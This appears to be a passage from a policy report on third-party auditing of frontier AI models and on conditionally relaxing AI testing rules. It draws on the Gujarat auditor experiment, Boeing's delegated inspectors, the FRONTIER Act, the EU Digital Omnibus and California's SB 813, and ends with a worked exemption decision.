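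The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it seems to have much less reason to withhold which risks the process covers or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the process duplicates a proposed testing rule or leaves a gap that the rule would fill.

### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

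An audit is of little use if the company then gives the public a different model or a weaker filter. Auditors should first record what they examined, including the model version, the filter's settings, the hidden instructions that steer the model and how users reach it. The developer can also supply a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters any number in the weights. However, a fingerprint of the audited files doesn't show which files the live service is using.

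Brundage and colleagues therefore want second-level auditors to develop statistical signatures. An auditor could give the audited model and the public service the same harmless prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the auditor asks each 500 times to name a colour, and the audited model answers "red" 200 times and the public service 125 times. So large a difference would almost never occur by chance, so the two probably differ in their weights or settings. Real signatures would use many prompts, because two different models could give similar answers to a single prompt.

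The auditor should use ordinary accounts, as in an unannounced test. The accounts should be from different countries and subscription types, and the auditor should use them at different times of day, since a service may direct users to different models. The auditor should also run a separate comparison of the filter, using harmful prompts, because a company can loosen the filter without changing the model.

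Methods that rely less on sampling will take longer to develop. At the highest assurance level, chips would certify which software they were running, and tamper-evident records would link that software to the version the auditors had examined. Until these methods are available, the developer should have to announce significant changes in advance, and the auditors should repeat the comparison at irregular intervals. If the auditors find a difference, the agency shouldn't rely on the audit for the live service until the developer has explained the difference and the auditors have tested the new version.

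## Who pays and supervises the auditors

An auditor with full access may still write a gentle report if the company can hire someone else next year. Auditor independence means that the company under examination can't influence what the auditor finds or says. It has several parts, and an auditor may have some without the others:

- Choice: who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss it?
- Payment: who pays, and can the amount depend on the result?
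- Scope: who decides what the auditor examines?
- Publication: who sees the report, and who can edit or withhold it?
- Discipline: who checks the auditor's work and punishes bad work?

An honest auditor can still mislead people if the client sets the scope. Suppose a developer hires a careful auditor to test its filter, but only on requests that fit in a single message. The auditor tries 1,000 of these, finds that the filter stops 980, and accurately reports a rate of 98%. If half of real attacks span several messages and the filter stops only 30% of those, it stops 64% of attacks overall. A legislator who hears that an independent auditor confirmed the 98% figure will think the filter is much better than it is.

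### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000.

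Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a two-year package of changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
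- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the usual system, but the researchers also had some of them backchecked for comparison. The table shows how many readings of particles in boiler smoke fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where a false reading attracts little attention.

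| Source of the reading | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded this limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the reform, so the incentives mattered, not just which auditors took part.

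The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest report.

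The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got assignment, central payment, higher fees and backchecks together. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor could take a side payment from the plant if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own auditors.

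"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors", which reports the Gujarat experiment, cautions that its results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can examine frontier AI models, so a random draw might often pick an auditor without the right skills. The White House accord has six signatories, so an auditor that offends one of them risks a large share of its future income. A backchecker can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument, but a developer may have changed its model by then.

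Backchecks seem the easiest part to copy. If six AI audits cost $1 million each, repeating a fifth of the work would add roughly $1.2 million.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

A regulator can also lose control when it lets a company's own staff do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows employees of American aircraft makers to do much of the certification work on a new aircraft. The company chooses and pays them, but they act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing used this system for its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

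The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful than it had first described to the agency. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

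The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

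Delegation has advantages. The FAA relied on it for decades while flying became very safe, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system effective in January 2020. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the law that December, but required the FAA to approve the people companies select.

The people who checked Boeing's work were its own employees, so they had a stronger conflict of interest than an outside AI auditor would have. But an outside auditor that reports only to its client could leave a regulator just as uninformed. An agency that delegates nearly all the testing may also lose the expertise to notice when something is missing.

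### The accord's undefined auditors

The White House accord includes a promise of independent auditors but doesn't define independence. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that it doesn't specify who may conduct the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm examines controls it helped design. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

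Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she could profit if governments or customers came to expect accreditation. Her complaint about the accord is still correct, as its four commitments show. Her financial interest matters more when she proposes remedies. Minimum qualifications could keep out incompetent auditors, but they could also exclude small, unaccredited research groups that are good at breaking safeguards. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and traditional assurance firms have different skills and that an assessment needs both. She also warns against making assessments too expensive for smaller developers.

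The signatories could fix part of this without a law. When they name their auditors, they could disclose the scope of each contract, any other business they do with the auditor, and whether the auditor may publish findings the developer dislikes.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, would require large AI developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The audit requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

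A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization." This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows them. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers certain incidents, such as an autonomous cyberattack, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

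A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to submit their testing methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require them to disclose their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. This rule would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so verifiers would have a strong reason to report problems.

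Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. They would have to describe any material limits on scope or access, so an honest auditor who tested only single messages would have to disclose that. If a verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the backchecks in Gujarat.

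| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, reformed system | White House accord | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Plant | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | Plant | Central fund | Developer | Developer, under rules still to be written |
| Who sets the scope | Regulator | Regulator | Not specified | Commerce Department sets a minimum |
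| Who gets the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Board committee | Developer and Commerce Department; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Who punishes bad work | Regulator, on paper | Regulator; inaccurate auditors also earn less | Not specified | Commerce Department, by revoking the licence |

The main weakness is that developers would still choose their verifiers. The bill doesn't limit when developers can dismiss them, and it explicitly bans paying for results only in the rules for the yearly audit. Licensed verifiers could therefore compete for a few very rich clients by being lenient. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market and the verifiers' independence.

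People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might become verifiers, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with it, the threat of losing their licence would be the main deterrent to carelessness. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill does require companies and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years.

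The bill would protect developers from new state duties concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, though states could still protect children and enforce general laws. It would also protect developers by requiring federal officials who wanted to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk to use an emergency procedure with deadlines, a hearing and court review. The bill doesn't shield developers from lawsuits by people their models harm.

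Neither benefit depends on a good report from a verifier. The limits on state laws have no separate start date, so they would apply once the bill became law. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the under secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The licensing rules could take six months, so the first verifier might not start for 18 months or more. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. Yearly audits and published frameworks would cover part of the gap, but they would not establish whether the safeguards were adequate.

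The bill's six sponsors are evenly split between the parties. They wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and listed no further action by early September. Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

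### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal staff test models and inspect each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers would come in later, one risk area at a time, once the regulator had certified that enough were available. At first each developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government. Eventually the developer would choose one and the government would assign another.

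Of these proposals, the assigned verifier comes closest to Gujarat's reform. ARI would also never let private firms decide whether a framework is adequate, because it regards that as a public policy judgment. A verifier can measure how often a filter fails, but officials who answer to the public should decide whether a model's benefits justify a risk of mass death.

Staff would be the main cost. ARI lists five risk areas, so reviewing six developers once in each area would take 30 reviews. If each review took eight examiners two months, one round a year would occupy 40 people full-time, and two rounds would occupy 80. At $400,000 each, 80 examiners would cost $32 million a year. Recruiting examiners may be harder than paying them, because developers want to hire the same people. ARI expects that the government could maintain the necessary expertise but probably not the volume of examinations.

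Government examiners can be unaccountable too. ARI says the Trump administration is already regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Published standards and court review would matter as much under this design as under the others.

### An industry body or a supervisor of auditors

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would fund an industry standards body, which could offer salaries that a government agency can't match. Its engineers would know the technology well and could update tests quickly. The difficulty is again the small number of companies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, his model, has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. A body funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Those developers might also agree on tests that all of them could pass, or that newcomers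 would struggle to afford. Compulsory membership and a federal supervisor with power over the body's rules would reduce these risks, but both would require legislation.

Brundage and colleagues favour supervising the auditors, with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. It is a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the law that created the board.

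The board's record suggests that supervision is useful but limited. The board reported that in about 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits may be lower, because the board concentrates on riskier ones. Investors would hardly know about these failures without inspections, but more than 20 years of inspections have not eliminated them.

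An AI version could inspect every frontier audit, because there would be so few. But it would need its own experts, and its cost would come on top of the cost of the developer's internal team and its auditor. It also wouldn't change who picks the auditor, which was one of the things the Gujarat reform changed.

An agency considering a single request to relax a rule doesn't have to wait for any of these institutions. In the invented case, the agency could choose the auditor for the developer's filter and set the scope of the audit itself. The developer could pay a fixed fee into an escrow account before the work starts, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. The developer would have a reason to agree, since it is asking for the lighter rule.

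## Relaxing a rule on conditions

An agency with a good audit result can grant a conditional relaxation instead of keeping its testing rule unchanged or repealing it. The agency loosens the rule for as long as the company meets stated conditions and somebody checks that it does. If the conditions fail, the full rule returns.

### Six ways to loosen a rule

A safeguard can replace a rule only if it is in operation, covers what the rule covers, works, and will stay in place, and if the rule would then add too little to justify its burden. Each form of relaxation mainly protects the regulator against being wrong about one of these five points.

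| Form | What changes | Premise it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Delay with an end date | The duty starts later, on a date the regulator sets now | In operation: the duty begins even if the promised safeguard never arrives |
| Exemption for verified firms | Companies that pass a check no longer have the duty | Coverage: competitors without the safeguard stay under the rule |
| Lighter reporting | Companies keep the protective duty but file less paperwork | Cost: the rule gets cheaper and still adds protection |
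| Supervised trial | A few companies work under looser rules for a limited time while the regulator watches | Works: the regulator sees results before many people depend on the safeguard |
| Presumption of care | Courts assume that a certified developer was careful unless evidence shows otherwise | Stays in place: the protection ends when the certificate does |
| Alternative compliance | A company may use a different measure that protects people equally well | Works: the company has to show equal effect first |

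No single form protects all five premises, so an agency will often combine several forms. A delay alone does not show whether a filter works. A presumption of care matters only after someone has been hurt and sues, so it is poorly suited to catastrophic harm. If a developer mainly objects to the paperwork, lighter reporting solves the problem at little risk.

### Writing the conditions

The conditions decide whether a relaxation can be undone in practice. An agency can write them in six steps:

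1. State the outcome. "The filter stops at least 97% of hacking requests from testers who are new to it" is an outcome. "The company maintains a state-of-the-art filter" is too vague to check.
2. Name the evidence and the checker. The agency should choose the auditor and specify which versions and settings the auditor examines.
3. Set an expiry date. Renewal should require fresh evidence, and if the agency does nothing, the relaxation should end.
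4. Require notice of changes. The developer should tell the agency before it loosens a threshold, replaces the model or opens a new route to it.
5. Define the events that restore the rule, such as a failed check, a missed report or a refusal to give the auditor access.
6. Attach penalties for false statements. If lying saves a developer $20 million and the agency catches one lie in four, the penalty has to exceed $80 million before lying stops paying.

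### Why the rule should return automatically

An agency with the power to restore a rule may never use it. By the time a filter fails, the developer may have ended its contracts with outside testers, and other companies may have built products on the model. The developer will say that the failure was minor and a repair is coming. To restore the rule, officials would have to gather evidence, write a decision and defend it in court, and until an attack happened, they would face no consequences for waiting.

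A rule relaxed on conditions can stay relaxed when those conditions are not met. After Congress banned the buzzer and interlock that had justified allowing detachable automatic seatbelts, the American road safety agency kept accepting the belts. Drugs with accelerated approval have stayed on sale while their confirmatory trials ran years late. When Indonesia restored access to Grok, it kept the power to block it again, but using that power would have taken a new decision.

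With automatic restoration, the agency makes the hard decision before it knows which company will fail. The developer then has to persuade the agency to act. Suppose a testing rule would prevent $200 million a year of harm from a failing filter. The public bears about $17 million of that harm if the rule returns a month after the filter fails, and $150 million if officials take nine months to decide.

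A poorly chosen trigger for restoring the rule will penalize good safeguards. Suppose testers send 400 unannounced requests each quarter, and a filter that is working properly lets through 3% of them, or 12 on average. If the rule returned whenever more than 12 got through, it would return about four times in ten even though the filter was working properly. With a limit of 24, that would happen less than once in 1,000 checks, and a filter that let through 10% of requests would still exceed the limit more than 99% of the time. If the filter worsened only slightly, letting through 5%, the change could go unnoticed for several quarters.

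A developer should be able to appeal, with the rule in force during the appeal. The developer should also keep a testing team on call, because it couldn't obey a reinstated rule without one.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The largest recent relaxation of AI rules had an end date but did not require companies to prove anything in return. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act would have imposed most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The duties include risk management, data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

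| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, kept their dates.

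Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were late, and because starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards. The European Commission also had the broader aim of making EU companies more competitive by cutting regulatory burdens, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). None of the regulation's 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain it, gives developers' own safeguards as a reason for the delay.

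The Commission originally wanted a flexible date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the duties would have taken effect six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and slow work on standards can't delay it. But if the standards were still missing when the date arrived, legislators would face pressure to postpone again, as they did repeatedly with car emission limits.

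A delay also does not settle whether the duties are worth the burden they impose. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has mainly given itself more time.

The effect will be permanent for some products, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a high-risk system for private use on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the requirements that a rival launching two days later must meet in full. The exemption may also discourage major safety redesigns, since they would end it.

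Another part of the omnibus does take safeguards into account. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The ban covers a general image tool if it lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output, including output from foreseeable attempts to get around them. A company that had only announced a filter would not meet that standard.

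The omnibus also contains several of the other forms of relaxation:

- Small and mid-sized companies may submit simplified technical documentation.
- Each member state must have a supervised testing scheme, or "regulatory sandbox", running by August 2027. A company and the authorities agree a plan for testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale.
- The Commission must specify by August 2027 where other EU product laws already protect people at least as well, so that companies can skip the matching AI Act duties. This is alternative compliance, though the substitute is another law and not a company's own safeguard.
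- The EU's AI Office can accept a company's commitments during an investigation, make them legally binding and close the case.

Binding commitments come closest to relaxing a rule based on a developer's promise. In the European Union, the AI Office can fine a company that breaks a commitment or supplies misleading information. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, which would be about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €20 billion. But if the facts change or the company breaks a commitment, the AI Office "may" reopen the case and doesn't have to, so the decision to reopen is still exposed to pressure.

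### California's SB 813

California considered protecting certified developers from lawsuits. Under the original SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product hurt someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

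The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but still puts the cars on the road. If one killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The company would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

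Under the bill's conditions, a certifier's designation would expire after three years, and the attorney general could revoke it if, for example, the certifier lost its independence or a certified model caused significant harm. But the certifiers would audit their own independence, and the bill didn't explain how the attorney general would monitor them. Three advocacy groups pointed out that a developer could keep its protection while the attorney general was trying to remove its certifier.

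Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that courts could already take good standards into account and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. The state's Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, objecting to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

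The idea was worth taking seriously because a developer that volunteered for scrutiny would get something valuable in return, and certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed it as a predictable framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

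In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a court could set aside if shown contrary evidence. This protection was much weaker, because an injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

By July 2026, even the presumption was gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records an amendment that gave audits a smaller role. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, together with a law creating a state registry of AI auditors. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. It does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers.

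A court in California can therefore give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one, which a blanket immunity would have prevented. But developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit, since they can't know in advance how much weight a court will give it.

### A worked decision

Suppose a rule requires outside testers to try to misuse a model every quarter, and a developer asks the agency for an exemption, saying a new filter blocks requests for hacking help. Quarterly testing would be strict by current standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 requires yearly audits, and a federal draft proposed checks twice a year.

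Each round costs the developer $5 million, or $20 million a year, including staff time and delayed updates. If the filter doesn't work, the tests would prevent $200 million of harm a year. So, as in the earlier example, the agency has to be more than 90% sure that the filter works.

| Evidence | Chance the filter works | Expected yearly harm without the tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 54% | $91 million | Keep the tests |
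| Plus a limited audit | 88% | $25 million | Keep the tests, lighten the reporting |
| Plus a deep audit and six months of use data | 96% | $9 million | Suspend the hacking tests for a year, on conditions |

If the developer has provided only the announcement, the agency refuses to relax the rule. It also tells the developer what evidence would change its decision.

The developer then pays for a limited six-week audit. The auditors try new prompts on the version the developer gives them, and the filter does well. If this result is as informative as the single passed test in the earlier example, the agency is now 88% sure that the filter works. The expected harm is still greater than the cost of the tests.

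The agency needs a different kind of evidence before it grants the exemption, even though the developer might propose granting it now and restoring the tests if problems appear. If the filter fails in real use, further prompt tests might miss the failure too. In the meantime, the agency lets the developer file one report a year on the filter instead of four, which doesn't reduce protection.

The deep audit corresponds to the second assurance level. The auditors confirm that the filter runs in the app and the public programming interface, but find that a version for large customers runs without it.

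The use data come from the filter's first six months, while the quarterly tests continue. In the first month, accounts get the filter at random. Reviewers examine 100,000 conversations from each group and find serious hacking help in 80 without the filter and 16 with it. The filter therefore cuts the rate by 80%, though with such small counts the true figure could be from about 66% to 88%. The rate stays close to 16 per 100,000 for the next five months, through two model updates.

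Suppose a working filter would produce evidence this good 90% of the time. A failing filter that had already passed the limited audit might do so 30% of the time, since both audits could share a blind spot. The agency is then about 96% sure that the filter works, and the expected harm is below the cost of the tests. It grants the relaxation on these terms:

1. Scope: the exemption covers only the hacking tests, and only for the app and the public interface. Tests for biological weapons continue, as do all tests of the version for large customers.
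2. Outcome: the filter lets through no more than 3% of unannounced requests on average, and serious hacking help appears in no more than 30 of every 100,000 conversations.
3. Evidence: a team that the agency chooses sends 400 new requests each quarter through ordinary accounts, and independent reviewers sample conversations every month. The developer pays both through an escrow account.
4. Changes: the developer gives 14 days' notice before it loosens the filter, replaces the model or adds a route to it. It can make urgent repairs immediately and report them the same day.
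5. Expiry: the exemption ends after 12 months unless the agency renews it on new evidence.
6. Restoration: the quarterly tests resume within 30 days if more than 24 of the 400 requests get through, the monthly figure exceeds 30, a report is more than ten days late, or the developer makes a change without notice. The tests continue during any appeal.
7. Honesty: a knowingly false statement costs $80 million. If the developer promptly reports a failure itself, the tests resume but there is no fine.

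If the checks, reviews, renewal audit and standby testers cost $5 million a year, the developer still saves $15 million, more than the $9 million of expected harm. These figures would not justify the same exemption for biological weapons, where the harm could be far larger and restoring the rule later could not undo it.

### Loopholes and excessive burdens

Critics of conditional relaxation worry that the conditions will mostly go unenforced. A small agency may grant 20 exemptions and have three people to watch them, while each company has a team of lawyers arguing for renewal. The expiry date and the rule on late reports are the best protections because they end exemptions and restore the original rule without any action by the agency, even if its staff are overwhelmed. Checks that the developer pays for and the agency controls also help, as does publishing the conditions and each quarter's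 results so that journalists and competitors can spot a breach. An agency that can't provide this much supervision should relax only the reporting requirements, or keep the rule as it is.

Another loophole opens if the agency renews expiring exemptions as a formality. It can reduce that risk by requiring a new auditor at each renewal and by publishing its reasons whenever it renews an exemption for a safeguard that has got worse.

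Developers, by contrast, worry that the conditions will cost as much as the rule. A company whose quarterly tests cost $4 million a year would lose money on the $5 million package above, so it would have no financial reason to build a better filter. The agency can scale the checks to the number of users and accept an audit that the company already had for another purpose. California's final SB 813 directs the state agency to let existing audits count where practicable.

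Uncertainty can discourage investment as much as cost does. A developer deciding whether to spend $10 million on a filter needs to know what standard the filter must meet and how long the reward will last. A published pass mark, a full year's relief and triggers that allow for chance variation provide this information. Under the notice condition, the agency should ask for a new audit only when a change is large or the quarterly results get worse, because developers would put off improvements if each one required an audit.
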